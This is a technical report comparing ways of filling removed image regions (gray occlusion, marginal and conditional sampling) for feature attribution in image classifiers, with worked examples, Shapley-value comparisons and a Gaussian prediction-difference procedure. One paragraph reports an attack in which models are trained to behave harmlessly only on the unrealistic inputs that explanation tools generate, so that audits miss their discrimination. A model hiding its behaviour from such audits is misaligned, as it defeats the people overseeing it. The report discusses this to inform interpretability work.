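# Conditional sampling for feature importance in image classifiers: how the choice of distribution changes the explanation

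## How removing part of an image shows what a classifier uses

Conditional sampling is a technique for measuring how much each part of an image contributes to a classifier's output. The analyst removes a small region, fills the gap with content that is plausible given the rest of the image, and records how much the output changes. It refines an older technique, occlusion, which covers the region with a gray square. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) call such methods removal-based explanations. They counted 26 published methods and found that three choices define each one: how it removes a feature, which behaviour of the model it measures, and how it turns the measurements into a score. This report is about the first choice.

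An image classifier is a function that takes the pixels of an image and returns one number for each class. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained an early example, described in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures in 1,000 categories. The network takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and returns 1,000 probabilities that sum to one, so when the probability of "pomeranian" falls, the probability of at least one other class rises.

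An attribution map is a heatmap that scores each pixel or region of an image by how much it contributed to one of the classifier's outputs. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the general idea as distributing credit or blame for a single prediction among the input features. For an image, the features are pixels or patches of pixels, and arranging their scores in the shape of the image gives the map. The map describes only the classifier. Robnik-Šikonja (2018), in *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction*, points out that an explanation can be correct when the prediction is wrong. If a classifier labels a husky "wolf" because of the snow behind it, a good map highlights the snow.

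### Occlusion

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether their network was locating the object in an image or relying on the surroundings. They covered one part of the image with a gray square, ran the classifier, and recorded the probability of the correct class. They repeated this with the square in different positions until it had covered the whole image. Suppose the probability is 0.9 on the original image and 0.3 with the square at some position. The drop of 0.6 is the score for that position, and the scores for all positions form the attribution map.

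It helps to separate two ingredients here. The mask marks which pixels the analyst removes and which stay. The filler is whatever goes into the removed part. If the mask has the value 1 for a pixel to keep and 0 for a pixel to remove, then at every pixel

altered image = mask × original + (1 − mask) × filler.

Occlusion slides the mask across the image and leaves the filler the same throughout.

In a test image of a pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face. With the face hidden and the ball still visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, one internal unit of the network responded most strongly to the lettering on the bodywork, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. The car example is a good argument for the method, since the strongest internal signal alone would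 have pointed to the wrong part. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network localizes objects, though they showed only three examples.

The procedure is easy to apply to any classifier because it needs no access to the inside of the network, but it is slow. Fleuret notes in his course slides, *Visualizing the processing in the input*, that it takes one run of the network per mask position, ideally with one position per pixel. For a 224 by 224 image, that means about 50,000 runs. In practice, people move the mask in larger steps and accept a coarser map.

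### Why a gray square is not missing information

The network receives only pixel values and has no separate signal for a missing region, so it processes a gray square as part of the image. Placing the square over a patch of fog changes almost nothing, but placing it over a red balloon replaces the colour and adds four straight edges that were not in the scene.

The choice of gray has some basis, because Zeiler and Fergus subtracted the average training image from every input before passing it to the network. Zero then represents the average colour at each pixel, and Covert and colleagues accordingly list occlusion among the methods that set removed features to zero. But zero is still a legitimate pixel value, and an ordinary image classifier has not been trained to treat it as missing. Covert and colleagues distinguish this case from that of a model that learns to do so because its developers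 blank out inputs during training.

Changing the colour doesn't help much. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a 2014 variant that uses a patch of random pixel values instead of gray, but a square of coloured noise is at least as unusual in a photograph as a gray square.

Training adjusts a classifier until its outputs are right on the training images, which also improves its outputs on similar images. It doesn't directly constrain the output on out-of-distribution images, which are unlike those in the training set. A photograph with a gray square in it is mildly out of distribution. So when the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the square may have hidden something the classifier was using, or the square itself may have pushed the output towards some other class. The attribution map records the sum of both effects, so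 they can't be separated using the map alone.

The pattern left by a mask can itself have a large effect on the prediction. In an experiment from *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), researchers blacked out 75 patches of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet images and passed the results to ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. Its predictions shifted towards classes unrelated to what remained visible, such as "crossword" and "jigsaw puzzle". This happened regardless of the order in which the researchers removed the patches. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) discusses one of these images, a flatworm that the network labels a crossword puzzle, and remarks that the label is not totally unreasonable because scattered black squares do look like a crossword. It concludes that replacing pixels with their mean, or with any other fixed value, does not necessarily remove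 information.

Seventy-five black patches disturb an image much more than one gray square does, covering more than a third of the area in an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The tennis ball in Zeiler and Fergus's example was actually in the picture, so the network seems to have used the remaining evidence there, as one would hope. The crossword result shows that the filler can produce a prediction by itself, though I don't think it discredits every occlusion map.

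### Three ways to treat a feature as unknown

The analyst wants to know what the classifier would predict if a feature were unknown. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proposed three ways to estimate this for classifiers in general in 2008, and Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues later addressed the problem for images in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017).

One way to remove a feature is to mark it as unknown, but few classifiers can handle unknown values. A decision tree can do so by following both branches when it reaches a question about the missing feature and averaging the results. A convolutional network needs a number at every pixel position, so it has no equivalent method.

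Another approach is to retrain the classifier without the feature. Zintgraf and colleagues call this clearly infeasible for deep networks, and a rough calculation supports them. Zeiler and Fergus needed around 12 days to train their network on a single graphics card. A 224 by 224 image divides into 196 tiles of 16 by 16 pixels, so retraining once per tile would have taken more than six years on that card. Faster hardware would reduce that time, but the more fundamental objection is that retraining produces a different network. As Covert and colleagues observe, its predictions are not based on the original model. A network trained without the dog's face may learn to rely on the tail, which reveals little about what the original network was doing.

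The remaining option is to keep the trained classifier as it is, fill the gap many times with different content, and average the predictions.

Vision transformers are an important exception to the claim that only averaging suits deep networks. This newer type of network cuts the image into patches and processes them as a set of separate units, so the analyst can leave some out. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* reports doing this with a small vision transformer, on the same images that had pushed ResNet-50 towards predicting crosswords. The transformer either kept its original prediction or gave a label that fitted what was still visible. The first option, leaving out part of the input, is therefore at least partly available for transformers, but averaging is still the only option for a convolutional network that is already trained.

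### The averaging formula and the three kinds of filler

Write x for the image, xᵢ for the content of the region under test, x∖i for everything else in the image, and c for the class of interest. The prediction with region i unknown is

p(c | x∖i) = Σ p(xᵢ | x∖i) · p(c | x∖i, xᵢ),

where the sum runs over every content the region could have. The second factor is the classifier's ordinary output with a particular content in place. The first is the probability of finding that content there, given the rest of the image. If the classifier's outputs were the true class probabilities, this would just be the law of total probability.

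Robnik-Šikonja works through a small example without images. Four inputs each take the value 0 or 1. The class is 1 if an odd number of the first three are 1, and 0 otherwise, so the fourth input is irrelevant. For the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, a perfect model gives class 0 a probability of 1. To score the first input, we hide it and average the model's probability for class 0 over the input's two possible values. That probability is 1 if the input is 1, and 0 if it is 0. With both values equally likely, the average is 0.5, so the first input scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The second and third inputs also score 0.5. The fourth scores 0 because hiding it doesn't change the probability.

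The example is also a best case for averaging, because all three inputs are indispensable. Robnik-Šikonja warns that removing one feature at a time can miss features that duplicate each other. If either eye is enough for a network to recognize a dog, covering just one changes nothing, so both score zero. Changing the filler does not fix this problem. Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over all orders of revealing the features, address it but require much more computation.

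Nobody can compute the sum exactly for images. A colour patch of 10 by 10 pixels holds 300 numbers, each with 256 possible levels, so the number of possible patches has more than 700 digits. The analyst instead draws some contents at random from a distribution, runs the classifier on the image with each one, and averages the outputs. That average depends on which distribution the contents come from.

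A **fixed-value filler** assigns all the probability to one replacement, such as gray or the mean colour. The sum then has only one term, and the method is called occlusion.

A **marginal filler** samples from p(xᵢ), the distribution of the region's content over all images, and ignores the rest of the image being explained. Zintgraf and colleagues implemented it by cutting patches from the same location in other images. Each patch is realistic on its own, but a patch of street may end up in the middle of a dog.

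A **conditional filler** draws from p(xᵢ | x∖i), the distribution the formula specifies. For example, it fills a gap in the sky with more sky. It needs a model of this distribution, which may be a Gaussian conditional (a bell-curve distribution fitted to small image patches) or an inpainter (a neural network trained to complete pictures).

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko used the marginal distribution in place of the conditional one, which quickly becomes infeasible to model as the number of features grows. Sarpong and Commey note that the two distributions give the same answer in general only if the features are independent of each other. Zintgraf and colleagues call the marginal distribution a very crude approximation for images, where a pixel's value depends heavily on its neighbours.

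Blurring, another common filler, fits the formula badly. Like gray, it follows a fixed rule, but it computes the new patch from the pixels it is supposed to remove. Covert and colleagues argue that this does not fully remove the feature. A large smooth object, such as a mountain, remains visible after blurring.

### Weight of evidence

Scoring a feature by the change in prediction when the analyst averages it out over a distribution is called prediction difference analysis (PDA). The change could be a plain difference in probability, as in the example with four inputs. Zintgraf and colleagues use the weight of evidence instead, which compares odds. The odds of a class with probability p are p / (1 − p), and the weight of evidence of region i is

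WEᵢ = log₂ odds(c | x) − log₂ odds(c | x∖i).

One unit corresponds to a doubling of the odds. A positive value means the region supported the class, and a negative value means removing it made the classifier more confident. Compared with a plain difference in probabilities, the logarithm gives more weight to changes near certainty. Going from 0.98 to 0.99 counts for about one unit, while going from 0.50 to 0.51 counts for about 0.06. Because the log odds are infinite at probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, Zintgraf and colleagues first shift every probability slightly away from those values.

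Suppose a classifier gives "pomeranian" a probability of 0.9 on a photograph, and the region being tested covers part of the dog's ear. To keep the calculation short, assume the region can contain only fur, grass, or plain gray. The classifier returns 0.9 with fur, 0.4 with grass, and 0.2 with gray. The original odds are 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and log₂ 9 is 3.17.

| Filler | Chance of fur | Chance of grass | Chance of gray | Averaged probability | Weight of evidence |
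|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed gray | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 5.17 |
| Marginal | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 3.17 |
| Conditional | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.17 |

For the conditional row, the average is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80, the odds are 4, and the weight of evidence is 3.17 − 2 = 1.17. Every row uses the same classifier, photograph and region, yet the score with fixed gray is more than four times the score with the conditional filler. The order of the rows can differ for other images. On an elephant's flank, for example, gray closely resembles what it replaces, so the fixed filler could easily give the lowest score of the three.

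In the scheme of Covert and colleagues, occlusion and PDA measure the same behaviour and summarize it by removing one feature at a time, differing only in how they remove it. Better fillers take more computation because each extra sample requires another run of the classifier at every mask position, and a conditional filler also needs a model to draw the samples from. How does the map change when the distribution changes, and how much more computation does that take?

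## What the score measures under each kind of filler

The effect of each filler is easy to calculate by hand for an image of two pixels. Suppose that, over all images, each pixel's brightness has mean 0 and variance 1, and the two have a correlation of 0.8, so a bright pixel usually has a bright neighbour. Zero is then average brightness, as it was in Zeiler and Fergus's network. If the pair follows a normal distribution and the second pixel has the value x₂, the first pixel's conditional distribution has mean 0.8x₂ and variance 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, or a standard deviation of 0.6. Its marginal distribution, which ignores x₂, has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

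Let the classifier's output be f = x₁, so it uses the first pixel and ignores the second. For now, a pixel's score is the output on the original image minus the average output when fillers replace that pixel. The weight of evidence comes in later.

### Relevant and hard to predict

For the image (1, 1), the output is 1. A zero filler lowers the output to 0, so the first pixel scores 1. A marginal filler draws values that average 0, so the pixel again scores 1. The first pixel is likely to be bright when its neighbour is 1, so a conditional filler draws values that average 0.8, and the score is only 0.2. The second pixel scores 0 in all three cases because changing it doesn't affect the output.

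If the second pixel changes to −1, the output stays at 1, and so does the first pixel's score with a zero or marginal filler. But the conditional filler now averages −0.8, so the score rises to 1 − (−0.8) = 1.8. This image is rare under the assumed distribution. The density at (1, −1) is about 1/85 of the density at (1, 1), and the first pixel is three conditional standard deviations from the value predicted from the second pixel.

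The same calculation works for any linear classifier f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. Replacing pixel i leaves every other term alone, so

score of pixel i = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average value of the filler).

The filler's average value is 0 for a zero filler, the pixel's mean over all images for a marginal filler, and the value that the rest of the image predicts for a conditional filler. The weight wᵢ measures how relevant the pixel is to the classifier, and with a conditional filler, the bracket measures how far the pixel departs from its prediction. The score is the product of the two, so a pixel scores high on a conditional map only if it is both relevant to the classifier and hard to predict from the rest of the image.

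A version of this rule also holds for nonlinear classifiers. If moving a pixel by one unit never changes the output by more than some amount L, the score can't exceed L times the average distance between the sampled values and the real one. The score is therefore low when the pixel barely affects the output, or when the surrounding pixels predict its value so closely that the samples fall near the real one.

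A conditional score of 0 doesn't mean that the model ignores the pixel. At (1, 1.25) the conditional filler averages exactly 1, so the first pixel scores 0 even though the output depends only on that pixel. Over many images, the root mean square of the conditional score is 0.6, compared with 1 for the marginal score. If the correlation were 0.99, it would be about 0.14. Adjacent pixels in a smooth part of a photograph can easily be that strongly correlated, so removing single pixels with a good conditional filler would leave much of the map nearly blank. This is one reason to remove patches instead of single pixels, since the contents of a whole patch are harder to predict.

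In practice the analyst has to estimate the distribution, and errors in the estimate change the score. If the analyst estimates the correlation as 0.6 when it is actually 0.8, the first pixel of the image (1, 1) gets a score of 0.4, double the correct value.

### Two pixels that always match

Suppose the two pixels are identical in every image and the classifier averages them, f = (x₁ + x₂)/2. At (1, 1) the output is 1. When the analyst removes the first pixel, the conditional filler can only put back a 1, because the second pixel is still visible. The output stays the same, so the first pixel scores 0, and by the same reasoning so does the second. The map is blank although the classifier uses both pixels. A zero or marginal filler gives each pixel a sensible-looking 0.5, but does so by running the classifier on images that never occur, such as (0, 1).

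In this example, the pixels duplicate each other in the images, but the classifier's output responds to each one separately, so they score 0 or 0.5 depending on the filler. This differs from the example of the dog whose two eyes both score zero, where the classifier itself treats the eyes as duplicates.

Removing both pixels together solves the problem in this example. Nothing is left to predict them from, so the average output falls to 0 and the pair scores 1. If the pixels have a correlation of 0.8 instead of matching perfectly, each pixel alone scores 0.1 and the pair still scores 1. With a conditional filler, the score therefore depends heavily on the size of the patch. A small patch inside a repeating texture can score close to zero even when a patch covering the whole texture scores high.

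### What the analyst averages

In the linear examples, such as f = x₁, averaging the outputs over many fillers gives the same number as running the classifier once on the average filler. Real networks are nonlinear, so the two numbers can differ widely. Suppose a patch on a zebra's flank could plausibly contain either of two stripe patterns, each black where the other is white, and the classifier returns a probability of 0.9 for "zebra" on the original image and with either pattern in place. The average output is 0.9, so the patch scores 0. The average of the two patterns is flat gray, and if the classifier returns 0.3 on the image with a gray patch, the patch scores 0.6. Gray has the smallest expected squared error of any single guess, but a zebra could not have a flat gray patch there.

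A single random sample avoids this problem but is noisy. At (1, 1) in the first example, the output from one conditional draw has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6, which is three times the score of 0.2 that the analyst wants to measure. Averaging n draws divides the standard deviation by √n, so 100 draws reduce it to 0.06. Some methods instead train a second network, called a surrogate, to predict the average output directly.

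The weight of evidence also depends on whether the analyst averages probabilities or log-odds across fillers. Suppose two equally likely fillers give probabilities of 0.99 and 0.5. The mean probability is 0.745, which has log₂ odds of about 1.5. The log₂ odds of the two separate probabilities are 6.6 and 0, and their mean is about 3.3. If the original probability was 0.99, the patch has a weight of evidence of 5.1 when the analyst averages probabilities and 3.3 with log-odds.

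Zintgraf and colleagues average the probabilities, as the formula for treating a region as unknown requires. Averaging log-odds would lose the formula's link to the law of total probability. Sarpong and Commey instead explain the raw class score, which the network computes before converting its scores into probabilities. In a two-class network with a single output, this score is the log-odds up to a constant factor, so averaging it means averaging log-odds.

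Averaging log-odds is also more sensitive to extreme outputs than averaging probabilities. If nine fillers give a probability of 0.5 and a tenth gives 0.999999, the log₂ odds of the mean probability are 0.29, but the mean of the log₂ odds is 1.99, all of it from the tenth filler. Both methods are legitimate, but their scores aren't comparable. This is a good reason for authors to state which output they are explaining, an item in Sarpong and Commey's reporting checklist.

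### Shapley values and the unused pixel

Removing one pixel at a time measures each pixel's effect only when all the others are visible. Shapley values also include its effect when some or all of the others are hidden. The value v(S) is the classifier's average output when the pixels in the set S keep their real values and the filler supplies the rest. The analyst starts with nothing visible, reveals the pixels one by one, and credits each pixel with the change in v when it appears. A pixel's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. An image's Shapley values add up to the output on the full image minus the average output with nothing visible.

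The Shapley value depends on the filler through the value function v, so it has a marginal and a conditional version. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, compare PDA with SHAP, the best-known family of Shapley explanations. Conditional SHAP removes features in the same way as PDA and explains the same output, and differs only in how it turns the changes in that output into a score.

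In the earlier example, f = x₁, the input is (1, 1), and the correlation is 0.8. With a conditional filler, the average output is 0 when neither pixel is visible, 1 when only the first is, 0.8 when only the second is, and 1 when both are. If the first pixel appears first, it gets 1 and the second gets 0. If the second pixel appears first, it gets 0.8, because its brightness makes a bright first pixel likely, and the first pixel gets the remaining 0.2. Averaging over the two orders gives the first pixel 0.6 and the second 0.4.

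So a pixel that the classifier does not use gets 40 per cent of the credit. Removing one pixel at a time never gives credit to an unused pixel, since replacing it cannot change the output, whatever the filler. Marginal Shapley values don't either, because the average output with only the second pixel visible is then 0, so the first pixel gets a credit of 1 and the second gets 0. The table gives the scores of both pixels in each example so far. The zero filler gives the same scores as the marginal one throughout, because these classifiers are linear and the pixels have mean 0.

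| Classifier and image | Marginal, one at a time | Conditional, one at a time | Marginal Shapley | Conditional Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = x₁, correlation 0.8, at (1, 1) | 1 and 0 | 0.2 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| f = x₁, correlation 0.8, at (1, −1) | 1 and 0 | 1.8 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1.4 and −0.4 |
| f = x₁, identical pixels, at (1, 1) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| f = (x₁ + x₂)/2, identical pixels, at (1, 1) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

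Shapley's axioms allow the unused pixel to receive credit, as Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) explain in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. In 1953 Shapley proved that his value is the only rule for dividing a joint payoff that meets four conditions, one of which is that a player who never adds anything gets nothing. These conditions apply to the set function v, and with a conditional filler, revealing the unused pixel changes v even though changing that pixel never changes f. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, conclude that the uniqueness proof gives no reason to prefer any of the versions in use. The proof identifies a unique division rule for a given v, but it doesn't say how to choose v.

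With Shapley values, the map for two matching pixels is no longer blank, because each pixel gets 0.5. But Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, prove that Shapley values can't distinguish redundancy, where features carry the same information, from synergy, where features have an effect only in combination. For example, let f = x₁x₂ with independent pixels of mean 0. At (1, 1), knowing one pixel leaves the average output at 0, so each pixel gets 0.5, as in the redundant case. One-at-a-time scores differ between the two cases, although the total to divide is 1 in both. Each pixel scores 1 for the product, while each matching pixel scores 0 with a conditional filler. This is a reason to keep the simpler score even when there is enough compute for Shapley values.

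Enouen and Liu suggest checking whether an additive model, one that sums a separate function of each feature, can match the original model's accuracy. If it can, they consider Shapley explanations generally trustworthy for that dataset. In their experiment on classifying bird photographs, the additive model was far less accurate than the original.

### Is occlusion a biased Shapley estimate?

Sarpong and Commey describe occlusion as a Shapley estimate from a single coalition, meaning that it measures a patch's contribution only when everything else is visible. They say the estimate is unbiased when the patch is independent of the rest of the image and biased otherwise, but the hand examples contradict both parts of that claim.

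Sarpong and Commey's running example is f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), with zero as the reference value. They calculate a Shapley value of ½ for each pixel. Occluding either pixel lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each has an occlusion score of 1, twice its Shapley value. The calculation doesn't use the correlation between the pixels, so this gap remains when they are independent. For f = x₁ with a correlation of 0.8, occlusion gives scores of 1 and 0, which equal the marginal Shapley values, so the estimate has no bias even though the pixels are dependent.

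If the classifier's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each pixel, then with a fixed or marginal filler a pixel contributes the same amount at every stage, and measuring it at the last stage is enough. When pixels interact, the last stage is usually unrepresentative. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, a paper about language models, prove that leave-one-out scores cannot be Shapley values except in a degenerate case. Pixels interact heavily in image classifiers, so an occlusion map is a poor substitute for a Shapley map, whatever the correlations in the data.

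Prediction difference analysis (PDA) measures the model's output minus its average output given the visible pixels. When the patch is independent of the rest of the image, its marginal and conditional distributions are the same, so filling it with samples from the marginal estimates this quantity without bias. Filling it with a gray square may still give the wrong score. For example, let f = x₁², where the pixels are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and gray is 0. The average output with the first pixel unknown is 1, so at x₁ = 1 the correct score is 1 − 1 = 0, but the gray square gives 1 − 0 = 1.

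### Describing the classifier or the data

Researchers disagree about whether the score of 0.4 for an unused pixel is a mistake. Lundberg and Lee's 2017 SHAP paper defined a missing feature by conditional averaging, but their software approximated this with the marginal distribution, assuming that features are independent. Other researchers then worked on better approximations of the conditional version. Janzing and colleagues argued in 2019 that this work was misguided because the marginal version was already correct.

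The argument for the marginal filler distinguishes the properties of an object in the world from the numbers fed into a classifier. In a photograph of a dog, neighbouring patches of fur on the ear look alike because they belong to the same dog, but an analyst can set one pixel to any value and leave its neighbour alone. Judea Pearl's theory of causation calls this an intervention, as distinct from an observation. Observing a bright pixel is evidence that its neighbour is bright, but setting a pixel to bright is not evidence about the neighbour. To find the effect of the pixels the analyst keeps, the marginal filler should therefore let the others vary as they do over all images, without adjusting them to match. The replaced pixels keep their correlations with each other and lose only their correlations with the kept pixels. The argument requires no knowledge of what causes what in the world,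 since the inputs of a program cause its output by construction.

Janzing and colleagues illustrate the problem with two binary features that always have the same value and a model that returns the first. The conditional Shapley value of the second feature is x₁/2 − 1/4. When both features are 1, the output is ½ above its average, and the second feature gets half of that difference, ¼. The marginal Shapley value of the second feature is 0.

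Sundararajan and Najmi make the same objection with an example where the unused feature identifies a rare case. Their model returns y² and ignores x. Nearly all the data are split evenly between the points (1, 1) and (1, 2), where the output is 1 or 4 and averages 2.5. Very rarely, the data contain (5, 5), where the output is 25. Knowing either x = 5 or y = 5 identifies this point, so the difference of 22.5 is split equally between the two features, and the unused x receives 11.25. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that in a fairness audit, a feature the developers deliberately excluded could receive a large attribution, leading the auditor to wrongly conclude that the model uses it. In a linear model they trained on data from 442 diabetes patients, seven of the ten features did not affect the prediction, yet all seven received nonzero conditional attributions.

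Janzing and colleagues also present numerical evidence, but it adds little to the argument. They tested linear functions on simulated data and smartphone sensor measurements, and found that marginal Shapley values were closer than conditional ones to each feature's true contribution. But they defined the true contribution as the feature's weight times its distance from its mean, which is the formula for the marginal Shapley value of a linear function. The marginal values were therefore certain to match it, apart from sampling error.

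The argument for conditional fillers starts from how the classifier behaves on impossible images. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye et al., 2020) is the paper usually cited for it. Enouen and Liu credit the paper with drawing attention to what happens when an explanation uses inputs outside the data manifold, the set of inputs that can actually occur. Sarpong and Commey describe its method as using a learned generative model to fill in the missing features so that the completed input remains realistic. Enouen and Liu also favour conditional fillers, writing that baseline and marginal methods overemphasize the model's algebraic structure at the expense of its statistical structure.

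For the two matching pixels, the classifiers f = x₁ + k(x₁ − x₂) give identical outputs on every image that can occur, whatever the value of k, because x₁ always equals x₂. No test set of real images could therefore tell them apart. With k = 0 the classifier depends only on the first pixel, with k = −1 only on the second, and with k = −½ it averages them. At (1, 1), a zero or marginal filler gives the first pixel a score of 1 + k and the second −k. For k = 10 the scores are 11 and −10, although the classifier's output is 1. For every k, a conditional filler gives both pixels a score of 0, and conditional Shapley values give both 0.5.

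Janzing and colleagues hold that these are different functions and that an explanation ought to distinguish them, which the marginal scores do perfectly. The difference also matters in practice. If a faulty sensor sets the first pixel to 0, the classifier with k = 10 returns −10 instead of 1, and the conditional scores don't reveal this risk. The opposing view is that k is arbitrary, because nothing in the training data determines it and two training runs could leave it at very different values. On this view, scores of 11 and −10 describe how the classifier extrapolates to images it will never receive. ResNet-50 labeling images with scattered black patches as crossword puzzles is a real case of such extrapolation.

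Scoring a classifier on unrealistic inputs also leaves room for deception. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues, who trained models that discriminate on realistic inputs but not on the unrealistic ones that common explanation software generates, so the resulting explanations show the harmless behaviour. In the two-pixel family, a developer who wanted to hide a classifier's use of the first pixel could set k = −1 without changing its output on any real image. This would not affect conditional scores, but only because they are the same for every classifier in the family.

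The framework of Covert and colleagues requires that the prediction with some features removed not depend on the values of those features. Filling with zeros, marginal samples or conditional samples all satisfy this requirement. To choose among them, Covert and colleagues consider the distribution of the data and argue that conditional averaging is the only option consistent with the standard axioms of probability.

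The first example shows the inconsistency they have in mind. Suppose the analyst knows that x₂ = 1 and is about to learn x₁. The output averages 0.8 over all images with x₂ = 1, so that is the best prediction before x₁ is known. A marginal filler gives 0 instead. The argument is sound if v(S) is meant to predict the output for a real image from partial information. Janzing and colleagues want v(S) to be the result of an intervention, and on that reading the two numbers need not agree.

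Conditional fillers also have a practical weakness. Sundararajan and Najmi examine the case where the analyst uses the training data as the distribution and averages over the examples that match the visible features. When feature values are continuous, no other example matches exactly, so the average covers only the example being explained, and all features receive equal Shapley credit whatever the model does. The filler is always the original content, so removing features one at a time gives every feature a score of 0. Photographs are an extreme case, because no two have the same pixels outside a patch.

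Sundararajan and Najmi tried treating values within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of each other as matches. They found that the attributions changed with the tolerance, and they saw no clear way to choose it. Any usable conditional filler therefore needs a model that generalizes beyond the training images, so the resulting map depends partly on that model's assumptions.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) titled their paper on this disagreement *True to the Model or True to the Data?* Xu, Chau and Burden (2025), in *From Abstract to Actionable*, still describe it as a trade-off, with marginal Shapley values true to the model and conditional ones true to the data. In their example of predicting house prices, marginal values attributed a $97,000 reduction in the predicted price to one house's floor area of 1,360 square feet, while conditional values attributed a $316,000 reduction to it.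 Floor area is correlated with other features of a house, so its conditional score can include credit for those too. Some of the gap may come from the approximations, however, because two ways of computing the marginal values also gave markedly different results on the same data.

Kumar and colleagues (2020) take a more radical position in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. They argue that Shapley values fail as a measure of feature importance in general, whichever version is used, because the game these values solve doesn't match what people want from an explanation. They would use Shapley values only in narrow settings where the numbers have a clear interpretation.

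The choice of filler seems to depend on what the analyst wants to know. Checking whether a program reads a particular input, or how it would react to a broken sensor, requires filler that breaks the correlations between inputs. An analyst who wants to know what evidence in a normal photograph supports the prediction should keep those correlations, because the classifier's reaction to impossible images doesn't answer that question. Most people who look at an attribution map probably want to know about this evidence, but the accuracy of a conditional map is limited by how well its filler imitates real images.

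The objection about unused features applies to conditional Shapley values, which give credit for information, but mostly not to PDA, which gives credit only when new content in a patch changes the output. A nonzero PDA score therefore proves that the output depends on something in the patch, although unused pixels in the same patch share the score. With a conditional filler, a zero or low score can mislead, because it may mean either that the classifier ignores the patch or that the surroundings already reveal what is in it. One check, based on the example of the two matching pixels, is to remove a larger region and see whether the score rises, though the larger region may also contain something else that the classifier uses.

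## Prediction difference analysis with a Gaussian conditional

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, so a table of how every pair of them varies together would have more than 11 billion entries. Zintgraf and colleagues instead modelled only small patches. They assumed that a pixel depends mostly on the pixels close to it, and that this dependence is the same everywhere in the image, so one model serves every position. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling, 2016), an earlier version of the same paper, gives the example of a red pixel in a clear blue sky. Red may be common over all images, but the neighbouring pixels are enough to show that it is very unlikely there.

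Neither assumption is exactly true. Pixels in one of a dog's eyes are related to pixels in the other, across the face, and sky is more common at the top of a photograph than at the bottom. For brain scans, where position clearly matters, also conditioning on location made the maps slightly easier to interpret.

### The procedure

1. Choose an inner patch of k by k pixels, and an outer patch of l by l pixels around it. The usual settings are k = 10 and l = 14, which leave a visible frame two pixels wide.
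2. Draw new content for the inner patch from its distribution given the frame.
3. Paste this content into a copy of the image, run the classifier and record the probability of the class. Do this ten times and average the probabilities.
4. Compute the weight of evidence from the average, and add it to a running total for every pixel in the inner patch.
5. Move the patches by one pixel and start again. After covering every position, divide each pixel's total by the number of inner patches that contained it.

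A 224 by 224 image has 215 × 215 = 46,225 positions for the inner patch, so a full map with ten samples at each position takes 462,250 runs of the classifier. Zintgraf and colleagues saw no significant difference with more than ten samples. The overlap between patches probably helps, because a pixel far enough from the border lies in 100 of them, so its score is based on 1,000 runs.

The overlap also blurs the map. Suppose only one pixel matters, and every patch containing it scores 1 while all others score 0. That pixel gets a final score of 1, but a pixel five columns away shares half of its patches with the first and gets 0.5. The single pixel appears on the map as a peak 19 pixels wide.

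Before computing the odds, prediction difference analysis replaces each probability p with (pN + 1)/(N + K), where N is the number of training images and K the number of classes. With 1.3 million images and 1,000 classes, a probability of 1 becomes 0.9992. This keeps the log-odds finite but compresses differences near certainty. A fall from 0.99999 to 0.9999 lowers the base-2 log-odds by 3.3 without the correction and by less than 0.2 with it.

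### The conditional mean and covariance

The model of the outer patch is a multivariate normal distribution, which extends the bell curve to many variables. It has a mean for each value in the patch and a covariance for each pair of values. Once some of the values are known, the rest still follow a normal distribution. Write h for the hidden values, v for the visible ones, μ for the means and Σ for the blocks of the covariance matrix. Then

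mean of h given v = μₕ + Σₕᵥ Σᵥᵥ⁻¹ (v − μᵥ)

covariance of h given v = Σₕₕ − Σₕᵥ Σᵥᵥ⁻¹ Σᵥₕ.

For the two pixels with correlation 0.8, these formulas give the mean of 0.8x₂ and the variance of 0.36 used earlier.

An outer patch of 14 by 14 pixels in three colours has 588 values, 300 in the inner patch and 288 in the frame around it. Each sample consists of the 300 hidden inner values, drawn given the 288 visible frame values. The matrix Σₕᵥ Σᵥᵥ⁻¹ has 300 rows and 288 columns, and each row holds the weights for predicting one hidden value from all the visible ones. Drawing a sample means computing this prediction for every hidden value and adding random noise with the conditional covariance.

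The visible values appear only in the formula for the mean, so a program can compute the conditional covariance once and reuse it for every image. Near the border of an image, the inner patch sits off-centre in the outer one and needs a different covariance, but there are only 25 possible arrangements in total.

### What a Gaussian cannot represent

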